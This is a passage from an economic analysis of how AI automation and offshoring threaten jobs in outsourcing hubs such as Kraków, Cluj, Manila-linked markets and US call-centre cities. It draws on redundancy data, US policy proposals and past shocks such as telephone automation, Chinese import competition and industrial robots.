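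Cluj-Napoca may be nearly as dependent as Kraków. If 15% of Romania's IT workers are there, they number 30,000 and hold 15% of the city's roughly 200,000 jobs. If four-fifths of Bulgaria's industry is in Sofia, it employs 80,000 of the city's about 700,000 workers, or 11%. Bucharest's share is probably about 9%, assuming it has 110,000 IT workers and 1.2 million jobs. Iași has a smaller software industry than Cluj, though Amazon has run a development centre there since 2005. All these shares rest on assumptions and could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

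Employers have also moved some processes from Poland to cheaper offices in Romania. But Romania ended its income-tax exemption for programmers in January 2025, so if IT hiring in Cluj has slowed since then, higher taxes could be part of the reason.

### Does speaking German protect a job?

A manufacturer that wants one office to deal with its suppliers in Germany, Italy and Sweden can hire language graduates and foreign residents in Kraków, whereas Manila has very few Swedish speakers. Germany is the largest market for Poland's centres and bought nearly $5 billion of their services in 2024, according to ABSL. The United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland each bought more than $2 billion.

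AI translation weakens this advantage because an accountant in Hyderabad can read a Swedish supplier's email in English and reply in Swedish. It can also reduce employment without moving any work. Suppose a centre has ten small language desks, each with enough work for 1.2 people. Each desk needs two people so that one can cover when the other is on holiday, so the centre employs 20. If AI translation lets everyone answer in every language, the centre has work for 12 people and might keep 14 to allow for absences. That would cut six jobs even though staff still handle every case.

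Machine translation replaces only part of what a German-speaking accountant does. When a supplier in Stuttgart disputes the tax on an invoice, the accountant needs to know German tax rules and may have to calm the supplier down on the phone. Clients evidently still pay for this, since Pro Progressio expected centres that serve Germany and Scandinavia to add jobs in 2026. But demand for routine freelance translation has already fallen sharply, so the language advantage is likely to last longer in disputes and tax work than in answering routine emails.

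### Ownership, accounting, wages and data rules

Foreign-owned centres employ 84.3% of the industry's workers in Poland. Many of these centres belong to the company they serve, while others belong to foreign contractors. In-house staff often know things that an AI agent can't look up, such as which supplier always sends its invoices late. But as with India's capability centres, the owner can automate without waiting for a contract to expire. It may also have its own centre in India, which makes moving the work there much simpler.

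The work itself offers somewhat better protection. According to ABSL, 63% of processes are now "mid-office" work, such as risk management and financial analysis, rather than simple data entry. Finance and accounting centres also take fewer voice calls than Philippine contractors. But AI agents can already match invoices to payments, and in Radio Kraków's *Grupowe zwolnienia w Krakowie. Ekspert*, Robert Szydło of the Kraków University of Economics says that algorithms and AI are taking over simple accounting jobs. From July 2030, EU rules will require electronic invoices for trade between businesses in different member states, so clerks will have even fewer invoices to type in.

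Higher wages make the jobs less secure. Median pay in Kraków was 8,597 zlotys a month in August 2025, or about $28,000 a year, up 9.6% from a year earlier. That is roughly three times the average compensation in Philippine outsourcing in 2021, so an employer saves much more in Kraków than in Manila by replacing a worker with AI or moving the job to India.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts sending personal data to countries without equivalent protection, including India. Companies can usually still send it if they sign standard contracts and check that the data will be safe, so the law adds cost and delay but rarely stops them from moving work there. It also does little to stop a company from using an AI agent on a server in Frankfurt. It does limit fully automated decisions, such as refusing someone a loan, and generally gives customers the right to request a human review.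 This protects some reviewers' jobs, though companies can locate them outside Kraków.

### Redundancy notices in Kraków

Polish employers must notify the local labour office before making collective redundancies. The figures for 2021–25 are from the Kraków labour office, and those for early 2026 are from WP Finanse's *1608 osób zwolnionych w pół roku. Fala redukcji w polskim mieście* (2026).

| Period | Employers giving notice | Planned redundancies |
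|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 17 | 5,637 |
| 2022 | 6 | 434 |
| 2023 | 12 | 954 |
| 2024 | 24 | 2,756 |
| 2025 | 34 | 4,443 |
| January–June 2026 | 23 | over 2,000 |

The total was highest in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a large number of notices is not in itself a sign of AI. Employers carried out about 3,200 of the redundancies they planned in 2025, mostly in business services. Even if all 3,200 had been in business services, the industry would have lost 3.2% of its jobs in the city.

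Other companies were still hiring. In the year to August 2025, employment in Kraków's information and communication sector, which includes software, rose by 8.8%, or about 6,100 jobs. Employment in finance and insurance fell by 7.4%, or about 900 jobs. Brzostowski expected business services to create about as many jobs as they lost in 2026, with more advanced posts replacing some of the old ones.

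In the first half of 2026, 18 workplaces dismissed 1,608 people, some of them under notices from 2025. Accounting, tax advice, software and data processing dominated the new notices, and one call-centre notice covered 150 people. But factories were cutting jobs too. Of the 683 redundancies planned in January, 285 were at one vehicle-parts maker and 364 were in finance, accounting and software combined.

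The cuts continued in the autumn. Super Express' *Zwolnienia grupowe w Małopolsce. Ponad 2600 pracowników dostało wypowiedzenia* reports that one employer gave notice in October of 900 job cuts in shared services. If the employer makes all of them, they will equal more than half the number of jobs cut through collective redundancies in the first half of the year.

Kraków's increase is not typical of Poland. In the region around Poznań, planned redundancies fell from 3,768 in 2024 to 3,095 in 2025, according to *Zwolnienia grupowe w Wielkopolsce w 2025 r* by Wojewódzki Urząd Pracy w Poznaniu. Nationally, employers gave notice of more than 97,500 redundancies in 2025, but the post office accounted for nearly half, Radio Kraków reported. The national total for the first nine months of 2026 was 33,600, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Co drugi biały kołnierzyk boi się o pracę. Dwa największe zagrożenia*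 (2026). At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 45,000, slightly below the 2025 total excluding the post office.

Layoff notices miss smaller cuts, because an employer with at least 300 staff has to give notice only if it dismisses 30 or more people within 30 days. A centre with 1,000 staff could dismiss 29 people a month, or 348 a year, without appearing in the figures. Piotr Kuron of LHH, a company that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, told Rzeczpospolita that there are many such cuts and that automation and AI are increasingly the reason. Notices can also overstate Kraków's losses, because some come from companies registered there that employ people elsewhere.

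### Did the jobs go to India or to AI?

Labour offices don't publish a count of redundancies by cause. Adam Biernat, who runs the Kraków office, listed automation, AI, reorganisation and moves to cheaper places as causes, but didn't rank them. Brzostowski named high wages and the resulting moves to cheaper countries as one of the main causes. Radio Kraków reported that the labour office had suggested inflation, a higher minimum wage and seasonal work as reasons for the rise in dismissals in early 2024.

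Reports about individual companies are more specific:

- **India.** HSBC is cutting about 400 jobs at its Kraków centre and plans to move some of the work to India, as Wiązowska (2026) reports in *Gigant finansowy ogranicza zatrudnienie w Polsce. Pracę straci 400 osób*. Rzeczpospolita also links cuts at Heineken and Electrolux in Kraków and Mars in Poznań to such moves. More than 150 people have lost jobs at Uber in Kraków, and Money.pl's *Uber zwalnia w biurze w Krakowie* (2026) quotes a worker who says the company brought in Indian staff for the dismissed employees to train.
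- **India and AI.** The drug company GSK is cutting 500 specialists and managers in Poznań, many of them in IT. According to unofficial information in Rzeczpospolita, some of the jobs will go to India and AI will replace others.
- **AI.** Booksy, a Polish company that makes appointment-booking software, is cutting about 200 jobs, a fifth of its staff. Its head, Stefan Batory, attributes this to a strategy based on AI, according to Interia Biznes' *To koniec pewnej ery w Booksy*. Booksy sells its own product and is not a service centre.
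- **Restructuring.** The bank Nordea is cutting 32 jobs in Łódź, its third round in ten months, as part of a global reorganisation, according to Interia Biznes' *Trzecia fala zwolnień w dziesięć miesięcy*.

The cuts at HSBC, Uber, GSK, Booksy and Nordea total about 1,280 jobs. Based on the reasons given, AI accounts for at least 200 of these, the number cut at Booksy, and at most 700, if it replaces everyone GSK dismisses. This range doesn't apply to redundancies in general, because newspapers mostly cover large, well-known employers.

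Weak demand explains other job losses, but mainly in manufacturing. Radio Kraków reports that a weak Western European economy and Chinese competitors are putting pressure on the car industry. In towns south-east of Kraków, two mining-machinery factories are cutting about 250 jobs in total because orders have collapsed. The regional redundancy totals include these jobs, even though they are unrelated to outsourced office work.

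Kuron says employers used to attribute job cuts to moves to India or Romania, but large global companies now openly cite AI, especially in IT services. His account includes cuts that are never reported to a labour office, but it is an impression rather than a count. Relocation and AI can also both contribute to the same cut. If an AI assistant helps a new employee in Hyderabad reach the standard of an experienced one in Kraków sooner, AI has made the job easier to move without automating it.

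### Finding another job

Most people who lose these jobs are looking for work in a strong labour market. Unemployment in Kraków was 2.6% in January 2026 and still below 3% in October. Even if all 1,608 people dismissed in the first half of the year had registered as unemployed, they would have accounted for about 270 registrations a month, compared with a total of 1,710 in January. Employers in Poland, Romania and Bulgaria also have fewer applicants because fewer young people are reaching working age than older people are retiring.

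But the number of people registered as unemployed in Kraków rose by 24% in the year to January, and by 40% among those under 30. Part of the overall increase came from a legal change that lets people register away from their official address. An expert quoted by Radio Kraków linked the rise among young people to the loss of service centres, where many graduates found their first job, and to AI reducing entry-level jobs. In the surrounding region of Małopolska, unemployment reached 4.9% in May 2026, up 0.8 percentage points in a year, according to WUP Kraków's *Informacja miesięczna o małopolskim rynku pracy* (2026).

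Even where unemployment is low, a dismissed specialist may not find a job that pays as well. GSK's IT posts were among the best-paid jobs in Poznań. If several centres lay off the same kind of accountant or programmer at once, many of those workers may have to accept lower pay.

### Ukraine

Ukraine's IT exports rose from about $6.9 billion in 2021 to $7.3 billion in 2022, despite Russia's full-scale invasion that February, then fell to about $6.7 billion in 2023 and $6.4 billion in 2024. The fall came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but export totals can't separate AI's effect from those of the war and of spending cuts at Western technology companies. The war gave clients strong reasons to send new projects elsewhere, and staff had to cope with power cuts and mobilisation.

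Emigration makes employment figures just as hard to interpret. Ukraine had about 300,000 IT specialists in 2023–24, roughly a fifth of them abroad. If a programmer moved from Kharkiv to Kraków and kept the same client, Ukraine might lose a job and Poland gain one without any change in the work. Some of Kraków's growth in software employment may have come from such moves.

Lviv, near the Polish border, was already a software centre and home to the large contractor SoftServe. In 2022 it took in IT workers from Kharkiv, Kyiv and other cities under attack, along with many other displaced people. Its IT workforce and population changed so abruptly that pre-war figures for IT workers' share of the population would be badly out of date. If Lviv loses IT jobs after the war, the cause could be AI replacing programmers or displaced workers returning home.

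## The United States: call-centre and back-office metropolitan areas

No American metropolitan area seems to depend on customer service work nearly as heavily as Metro Manila does. Customer service representatives hold 4.3% of jobs in Salt Lake City, the most specialised American area, while call centres probably provide about 10% of jobs in Metro Manila. American politicians' proposals to bring calls back from abroad could also give companies a stronger reason to automate them.

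### Where customer service jobs cluster

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.86 million customer service representatives in May 2023. The table lists the ten metropolitan areas where they made up the largest share of local jobs.

| Metropolitan area | Customer service jobs | Share of local jobs | Location quotient | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt Lake City, Utah | 34,170 | 4.3% | 2.26 | $43,780 |
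| Albany, Georgia | 2,450 | 4.1% | 2.18 | $33,230 |
| Lawrence, Kansas | 1,900 | 3.8% | 2.03 | $33,860 |
| Provo, Utah | 10,860 | 3.7% | 1.97 | $39,690 |
| Johnson City, Tennessee | 2,890 | 3.5% | 1.88 | $36,960 |
| Abilene, Texas | 2,540 | 3.5% | 1.85 | $36,670 |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 77,280 | 3.4% | 1.79 | $44,400 |
| Dubuque, Iowa | 1,880 | 3.2% | 1.71 | $46,500 |
| El Paso, Texas | 10,120 | 3.1% | 1.66 | $34,590 |
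| San Antonio, Texas | 33,890 | 3.1% | 1.65 | $41,220 |

Not all of these people work in call centres. Large general stores employ 188,580 of the national total, and some of those presumably work at returns desks. Business support services, the industry that includes call-centre contractors, employs only 269,120, or 9%. But the table leaves out claims clerks, billing clerks and computer support staff, so an area's total exposure could be well above the share shown.

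Every city needs some customer service staff for its own residents. If that need matches the national average of 18.8 representatives per 1,000 jobs, any representatives above that rate must be serving customers elsewhere. Albany has about 60,000 jobs, so it would need about 1,100 representatives. It has 2,450, a surplus of roughly 1,300, or 2.2% of local jobs. Phoenix has 2.29 million jobs and would need 43,000 representatives. Its surplus is 34,000, or 1.5% of local jobs.

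These surpluses probably underestimate the number of people who serve distant customers, because the national average already includes many of them, but they give an idea of scale. If AI agents took over all the surplus work, Albany would lose a larger share of its jobs, but Phoenix would have about 26 times as many people looking for work.

### Why employers chose these cities

Pay partly explains where these jobs are. Customer service representatives in San Jose, California, earned $58,690 on average in 2023, so an employer that put 500 of these jobs in Albany instead would have saved about $12.7 million a year in wages. These jobs make up less than half as large a share of employment in San Jose as they do nationally. The pattern seems to have lasted. In Columbia, South Carolina, the median representative earned 16% less than the national median in May 2025, according to Wagedex's *Customer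 Service Representatives in the Columbia Metro*, which republishes the official figures.

But Salt Lake City, Phoenix and Dubuque pay slightly more than the national average of $43,520. Employers there may accept higher wages because many suitable workers are available. Lawrence and Provo have big universities, whose students often want part-time work. El Paso and San Antonio have many people who can take calls in both English and Spanish. In Salt Lake City, a new centre can recruit from the 34,000 people who already do this job.

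A place can also be too small to staff a centre. If 30% of staff leave each year (an assumed figure), a centre with 500 workers needs 150 recruits a year. A city the size of Albany can probably supply them, but a town with 5,000 jobs would soon run out of recruits. This may be why no rural area matches the cities in the table. The highest rural share is 2.4%, in south central Kentucky.

Some of these specialisations are old. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Telemarketing centers in the U.S* (2007), the five counties with the most telemarketing jobs included Bexar County (San Antonio) and Tarrant County (Fort Worth).

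### What offshoring took away

Cheaper American cities could not compete with Manila on wages. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American phone and cable companies, and the FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers Through Onshoring* (2026) compares average salaries for customer service representatives:

- India: $2,904
- The Philippines: $5,115
- Mexico: $16,252
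- The United States: $46,372 in official data, or $66,809 according to the job site Indeed

The foreign figures also come from Indeed, whose American figure is 44% above the official one, so they are approximate. Even so, a representative in the Philippines costs a small fraction of what one in Albany does.

The number of customer service representatives in the United States grew even as companies moved call centres abroad. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* counted 2.07 million, and by 2023 the number had risen by 38%, more than twice as fast as American employment overall. The FCC wrote in a draft of its notice *Improving Customer Service and Consumer Protection* (2026) that many Americans lost their jobs when call centres moved abroad. Individual centres certainly closed, but customers were generating even more calls than companies sent abroad.

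Bureau of Labor Statistics figures imply that telemarketing fell from about 0.85 of every 1,000 American jobs in May 2020 to 0.54 in May 2023, a drop of more than a third. ChatGPT had been available for only six months by then, so it can explain little of the fall. Possible causes include offshoring, automatic dialling and people ignoring calls from unfamiliar numbers. The remaining jobs are still clustered. The Bureau's location quotients put telemarketing's share of jobs at 2.51 times the national share in Florida and 2.30 times in Virginia.

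More recently, customer service employment has begun to fall too. It was 2.73 million in May 2024, 4.6% lower than a year earlier, according to *Customer Service Representatives salary* on bls-wages.pages.dev, another site that republishes official data. Wagedex gives a projected fall of 5.5% by 2034, so the occupation may already be shrinking faster than forecasters expected. The official estimates combine three years of surveys, so a sudden drop shows up only gradually.

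### Two maps of exposure

General exposure scores point to different cities, because well-paid graduates such as programmers, lawyers and financial managers score highly. In a Brookings study, *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) asked which exposed workers would also struggle to find another job. Highly exposed workers who are well placed to adapt are most concentrated in technology centres such as San Jose and Seattle, while exposed workers who are poorly placed to adapt are most concentrated in smaller cities, especially in the Midwest and the Mountain West.

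The study took Eloundou's exposure scores for 356 occupations, which cover about 96% of the workforce, and added an index of adaptive capacity. The index has four parts:

- **Savings.** People with money in the bank can take longer to find a suitable job.
- **Age.** After the 2008 financial crisis, people aged 55–64 who lost a job were about 16 percentage points less likely to find another than those aged 35–44.
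- **Skills.** The study measures how far an occupation's skills are useful in other occupations, giving more weight to those expected to grow.
- **Local job density.** Changing jobs usually costs workers less in densely populated places.

Manning and colleagues measure each of the four parts in standard deviations from the average occupation, then combine them into an index. Suppose an occupation scores −1 for savings, −0.6 for age, −0.8 for skills and 0.4 for density. If the parts counted equally, its index would be −0.5, so its workers would be less able to adapt than average.

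About 37.1 million people work in the most exposed quarter of occupations. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and about 86% of these 6.1 million workers are women.

Most of these 6.1 million people are clerical workers rather than call-centre workers. The largest occupations that Manning and colleagues name are office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries (1.7 million), receptionists (965,000) and medical secretaries (831,000). Together they account for about 6 million, so the total cannot include the country's 2.7 million customer service representatives. That occupation must have fallen outside one of the study's two cut-offs, though its workers may still struggle after losing a job.

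This helps explain why the most vulnerable places are college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky. Universities and state governments employ many clerks. The vulnerable share ranges from 2.4% to 6.9% across metropolitan areas, with a national average of 3.9%. None of the towns the study singles out appears in the table of customer service centres. University secretaries, like government clerks in the Philippines, have no client pressing for lower prices.

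Like the exposure scores, the index gives every secretary the same score, even though one in Chicago has far more employers nearby than one in Laramie. It therefore shows where vulnerable occupations are common but doesn't measure how hard it would be to find work in a particular town. Manning and colleagues add that their evidence comes mostly from local layoffs. Transferable skills would help workers less if AI reduced hiring in several related occupations at once.

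The total is also sensitive to the cut-offs. The working paper *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) gives 6.1 million vulnerable workers, but a book chapter by Manning and Aguirre gives 3.3 million. Moving a single large occupation, such as office clerks, across a cut-off would account for most of the difference.

A later analysis by Brookings and the non-profit group Opportunity@Work covers skilled workers without a college degree and does include customer service. AllMind's *Millions of Americans face risk from AI disrupting vital 'gateway' jobs*, a brief automated summary, reports that 3.5 million of these workers combine high exposure with low adaptability. It places the exposed jobs mainly in the Northeast and the Sun Belt, the southern band of states where Phoenix and San Antonio are located.

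### What layoff notices can show

American employers with at least 100 staff generally have to give 60 days' notice of large layoffs, but federal law doesn't require them to state a cause, and it exempts many cuts. A centre with 600 workers could dismiss 150 without notice, because a layoff of that size is covered only if it affects at least a third of the staff. Some states have stricter rules, and New York has asked employers since 2025 whether automation contributed to layoffs.

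A stated cause can also mislead. If a bank gives its simple calls to an AI agent and cancels a contract, the contractor may truthfully cite the loss of a client as the reason for its layoffs. An employer that shrinks by leaving vacancies unfilled, as Salesforce says it partly did, files no notice. Layoff notices are therefore useful for spotting a closure in Albany or Abilene, but they cannot show how many American call-centre jobs AI has removed.

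### The Keep Call Centers in America bill

In July 2025, Senators Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, and Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, introduced a bill to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad. Gallego's office explains the bill's provisions in *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025 Section by Section* (2025).

A company would have to tell the Department of Labor 120 days before moving call-centre work overseas. The department would put the company on a public list, and the company could not get new federal grants or guaranteed loans for five years unless it brought the work back. A company that already had an award would pay a monthly penalty of 8.3% of the money it had received, which adds up to almost the full amount in a year. Federal contractors would have to do all call-centre work for the government inside the United States.

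The bill would also require customer service workers to state their location at the start of a conversation, and companies to disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. In either case, the customer could ask for an immediate transfer to a person in the United States. These rules would take effect a year after the bill became law.

The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* has made little progress. The Senate sent it to committee on the day it was introduced, and CongressDocket's page on the bill lists no action since. The U.S. Congress record (2025) shows a House version from that August. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless they pass first.

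The Communications Workers of America, a union, was still campaigning for the Senate bill in autumn 2026 and supporting two similar bills in Michigan, according to *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*, an episode of America's Work Force Union Podcast. Texas, Louisiana and New York have passed comparable laws, according to the episode.

### The FCC's proposals

The FCC can act without a new law, but mainly on the companies it regulates. In March 2026 it voted to consult on rules for phone, cable and satellite television companies, including their internet services. It gave confusing service, robocalls and the security of customers' data as reasons (FCC, 2026).

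The most important proposal would cap the share of customer service calls that a company's foreign centres can handle. The FCC suggests 30% as a possible limit and asks whether to phase it in, since companies would need time to find American staff and offices. Customers could also ask for a transfer to the United States, without waiting longer than people whose calls went there first. American centres would have to handle all calls involving passwords, bank details or social security numbers, regardless of the cap. Workers abroad would need to be proficient in "American Standard English".

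Companies outside telecommunications are worried too, because the FCC also asks whether it could extend some rules to other businesses that use American phone numbers. The NRF, a retail trade body, objected in *Washington’s unnecessary push to control retail customer service operations* (2026). The consultation closed in June, and the rules were still proposals in November, when The Straits Times discussed their possible effects on the Philippines.

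### More American jobs, or more automation?

Suppose a phone company's customers make 10 million calls a year, and workers in the Philippines answer 6 million of them. Under a 30% cap on calls answered abroad, only 3 million could stay there, and the other 3 million would move to the United States. If each worker answers 10,000 calls a year, the company would need 300 more U.S. workers. At the salaries in the FCC's notice, annual wages for those 300 jobs would rise from $1.5 million to $13.9 million.

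The company could instead give those 3 million calls to an AI agent. If the agent cost $15,000 a year for each worker it replaced, it would be much cheaper than a worker in the United States, who earns about $46,000, but more expensive than one in the Philippines, who earns about $5,000. The FCC asks whether companies would use AI to reduce their staff costs.

The number of new American jobs would then depend on how the FCC counted the calls. If calls to an AI agent on an American server counted towards the 10 million, the company would meet the cap without hiring anyone. If only calls to people counted, the total would be 7 million, of which 2.1 million could stay abroad. The company would have to move another 900,000 calls to the United States and hire 90 people.

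The Senate bill would protect more American jobs from automation, because customers could insist on speaking to a person. If a fifth of the 3 million callers did so, the company would need 60 American workers. But the bill's financial penalties apply to moving work overseas, not to automating it. A company would go on the public list if it moved its San Antonio centre to Cebu, but not if it replaced the centre with an AI agent.

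The FCC's rule on sensitive calls might also create fewer jobs than it seems likely to, since password resets are among the easiest requests to automate. Complaints about disputed bills are more likely to create jobs.

Any jobs that did return would probably go to places that already have experienced staff, or to people working from home. If all 300 jobs in the example went to Albany, they would raise its employment by 0.5%, but in Phoenix the increase would be negligible.

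The proposals could affect Philippine employment even if they never take effect. J.C. Punongbayan suggests in The Straits Times that clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines while they wait to see what the rules will be. The country would then lose jobs without American workers or AI agents taking them over.

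## What earlier offshoring and automation shocks did to places

No city has yet lost most of its outsourced office work to AI. The closest evidence comes from places where machines or foreign competitors took over many jobs. Some of those places eventually had as many jobs as before, but mostly different people held them. Workers who had built a career in the old job often ended up with lower pay or no work.

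### When telephone exchanges went automatic

In 1920, most Americans making a local call told an operator the number, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Like call-centre work, the job was fast and repetitive and required a pleasant voice and patience with irritable customers, and up to 40% of operators left each year. About 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs were operators. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, did not hire Black operators until after 1940.

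AT&T began replacing operators with dial telephones and automatic switches in 1919. Preparing an exchange usually took two or three years, but the changeover took minutes. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares similar cities that changed over at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, waited until 1939. Of the 2,845 smaller cities in the study, 261 had changed over by 1940. In those cities, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50–80%, which removed nearly 2% of young women's jobs.

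The operators themselves were harder to trace, because most women changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had put online to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods, to see whether operators had fared worse in cities that automated than in cities that didn't.

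Operators over 25 lost the most: ten years later, they were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job than they would have been without the changeover. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain. Operators of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation than they would have been without the changeover. Older operators were also more likely to have moved away. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, 18 were back with the telephone company by the end of the first year, and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, in offices and on other companies' switchboards. About a third had no recorded job.

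Girls who grew up after the change did much better. In cities that had automated, women aged 16–25 were as likely to have a job as similar women elsewhere. For every 100 of them in work, 1.5 fewer were operators, 0.8 more worked in restaurants and 0.5 more were typists or secretaries. Most of the extra secretaries worked in local industries that had not employed any before. For example, a doctor might have hired a stenographer to take notes on patients. But the typical occupation of the youngest women paid about 2% less.

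The finding that young women's employment didn't fall is imprecise. The changeover removed operator jobs equal to 0.66% of all young women, including those who didn't work. Its estimated effect on their total employment is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, so the estimate alone can't quite rule out that nothing replaced the lost jobs. The growth in restaurant and secretarial work makes replacement much more plausible.

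Whether new jobs replaced the lost ones also depended on a city's other employers. Young women's employment did fall after the changeover in cities hit hardest by the Great Depression, and the results were worse in manufacturing cities, where factories mainly hired men.

Nationally, the change was slow. Dials were on 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last exchange did not change over until 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that operators' work was connected to nearly every other part of the company's business. Today's outsourcing clients have a similar problem when they try to connect an AI agent to several old computer systems.

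### Competition from Chinese factories

American imports from China grew rapidly in the 1990s and even faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The American factories that competed with these imports made goods such as furniture, clothes, toys and electronics, and were concentrated in certain parts of the country. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared commuting zones with many jobs in those industries to zones with few. It used China's exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growth from changes within America. Each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by about 0.6 percentage points.

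*The China shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson's review of the later research, concludes that the harm from import competition is most visible where the exposed industries were located. Many economists had expected workers to change industry or move, so that no one place would suffer much. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), also by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, found that employment rates and incomes in the exposed places were still lower in 2019, although the growth in import competition had levelled off around 2010. The damage was worse in places that had fewer graduates or relied on a narrow range of industries.

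Those studies describe places, whose residents change over 20 years. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used records that follow individual workers from job to job to measure separately what happened to the original workers. The table shows how a commuting zone one standard deviation more exposed than average changed after 2000, compared with an average one. The job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

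| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

By 2019 the exposed places had lost about one in seven manufacturing jobs but had added more jobs than that in other work. Their employment rate was still lower because their working-age population had grown faster than employment. For example, a town where 75,000 of 100,000 working-age residents have jobs has an employment rate of 75%. If it gains 2,100 jobs and 4,000 working-age residents, the rate falls to 74.1%.

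Many of the people who took the new jobs had been children in 2000 or were immigrants starting their first job in America. A disproportionate share were women, graduates or Hispanic people. The jobs were mainly in relatively low-paying industries, such as shops, restaurants, schools and local health care.

The original factory workers had a harder time. In 2010, their employment rate was about 1 percentage point lower in places exposed to Chinese competition than elsewhere. By 2019 it had mostly caught up, but many had different jobs. Compared with similar workers elsewhere, for every 100 of them, 1.2 fewer still worked in a local factory and 2.5 more had another kind of job in the same area. Another 1.6 fewer had a job in another area, so exposure made them less likely to leave. Workers who had earned the most in 2000 recovered nearly all their losses, while those who had earned less became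 less likely to get a well-paid job.

Most of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment came from factories hiring fewer young people, particularly white men without degrees. American payroll data on AI shows the same pattern so far. A region can lose an industry this way without many closures.

The employment-rate figure for 2019 has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. The evidence for lower employment in 2010 is much stronger. Like other comparisons between regions, these figures leave out nationwide effects, such as lower prices in shops.

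Autor and colleagues suggest that one reason service jobs grew in places that had lost factories is that the factory workers aged, and their federal pensions and health insurance brought in money from the rest of the country, which paid for nurses and care workers. They offer this as an idea for further research rather than a result. If it is right, Cebu could not expect a similar recovery, because a call-centre worker who loses her job at 30 has no pension to spend. Money from relatives abroad would help some Filipino families, but it wouldn't necessarily go to the cities that lose jobs.

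Other countries' experience depended on what they sold. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs than the United States and Britain because their exports to China grew strongly. In Japan, areas specialising in the industries where Chinese imports grew most gained jobs, partly because their factories could use cheaper Chinese parts. Outsourcing cities could similarly gain from AI if it helps them sell something new, but not if their clients can use the same AI to replace them.

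### Industrial robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied how factory robots affected American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They predicted each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly the same industries in Europe had adopted them. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. In an average commuting zone, this reduced the employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure.

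That is about six local jobs lost for each robot. A zone with 500,000 workers that added 500 robots would lose about 3,000 jobs. The losses were largest in manufacturing and among assembly and other blue-collar workers, but construction, shops and personal services also lost jobs because people who had lost factory wages spent less.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate a national loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, little more than half the local figure. When robots make cars cheaper, buyers everywhere have more money to spend on other things, which supports jobs outside the car towns. The national figure is less certain because it depends on a model of how regions trade with each other.

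With outsourced work, much of that compensating benefit would go abroad. If AI makes it cheaper to process an American insurer's claims, the gains go to the insurer and its customers, who are unlikely to spend much of the money in Manila. The loss to the Philippines as a whole could therefore be closer to Manila's loss than the American figures suggest.

Economists disagree about whether robots reduce employment. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), in *Will robot replace workers?*, combined 644 estimates from 33 studies and found an average effect on employment close to zero. They also found signs that researchers are more likely to publish negative estimates. *Robots and wages* (2025) combined 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found an average effect on wages near zero, with a preference for negative estimates in studies of the United States.

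Findings differ partly because studies cover different countries. In Germany, robots reduced manufacturing employment between 1994 and 2014, but growth in other industries seems to have made up for it. A study of 17 countries found no overall loss of work, although low-skilled workers lost out. Findings also depend on whether a study measures companies, industries or regions. A company that installs robots may hire more people because it takes orders from rivals, which then cut jobs. In France, Acemoglu and other economists found that companies with robots grew slightly, but that a 20% increase in robots across an industry reduced its employment by about 3.2%.

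The near-zero average combines countries, industries and companies with very different experiences, so harm in one place can cancel out gains in another. Robots could therefore still have harmed the American car towns. But the average is a good reason not to apply the figure of six jobs per robot to other countries or to AI.

Studies of robots' effects across borders are more directly relevant to outsourcing cities. Guarascio and colleagues cite research finding that robots in American factories reduced employment in the most exposed areas of Mexico and Colombia. In Mexico, the effect was strongest in areas that relied on foreign investment. A call-centre worker in Cebu could similarly lose her job if a bank in Texas starts using AI to answer its own calls.

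### Brazil's tariff cuts

Brazil, a middle-income country, cut its average import tariff from about 30% to 13% between 1990 and 1995, and some industries lost far more protection than others. In *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics* (2017), Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak compared regions with many workers in the hardest-hit industries to regions with few. They found that formal employment and earnings in the harder-hit regions kept falling further behind. The effect on earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10.

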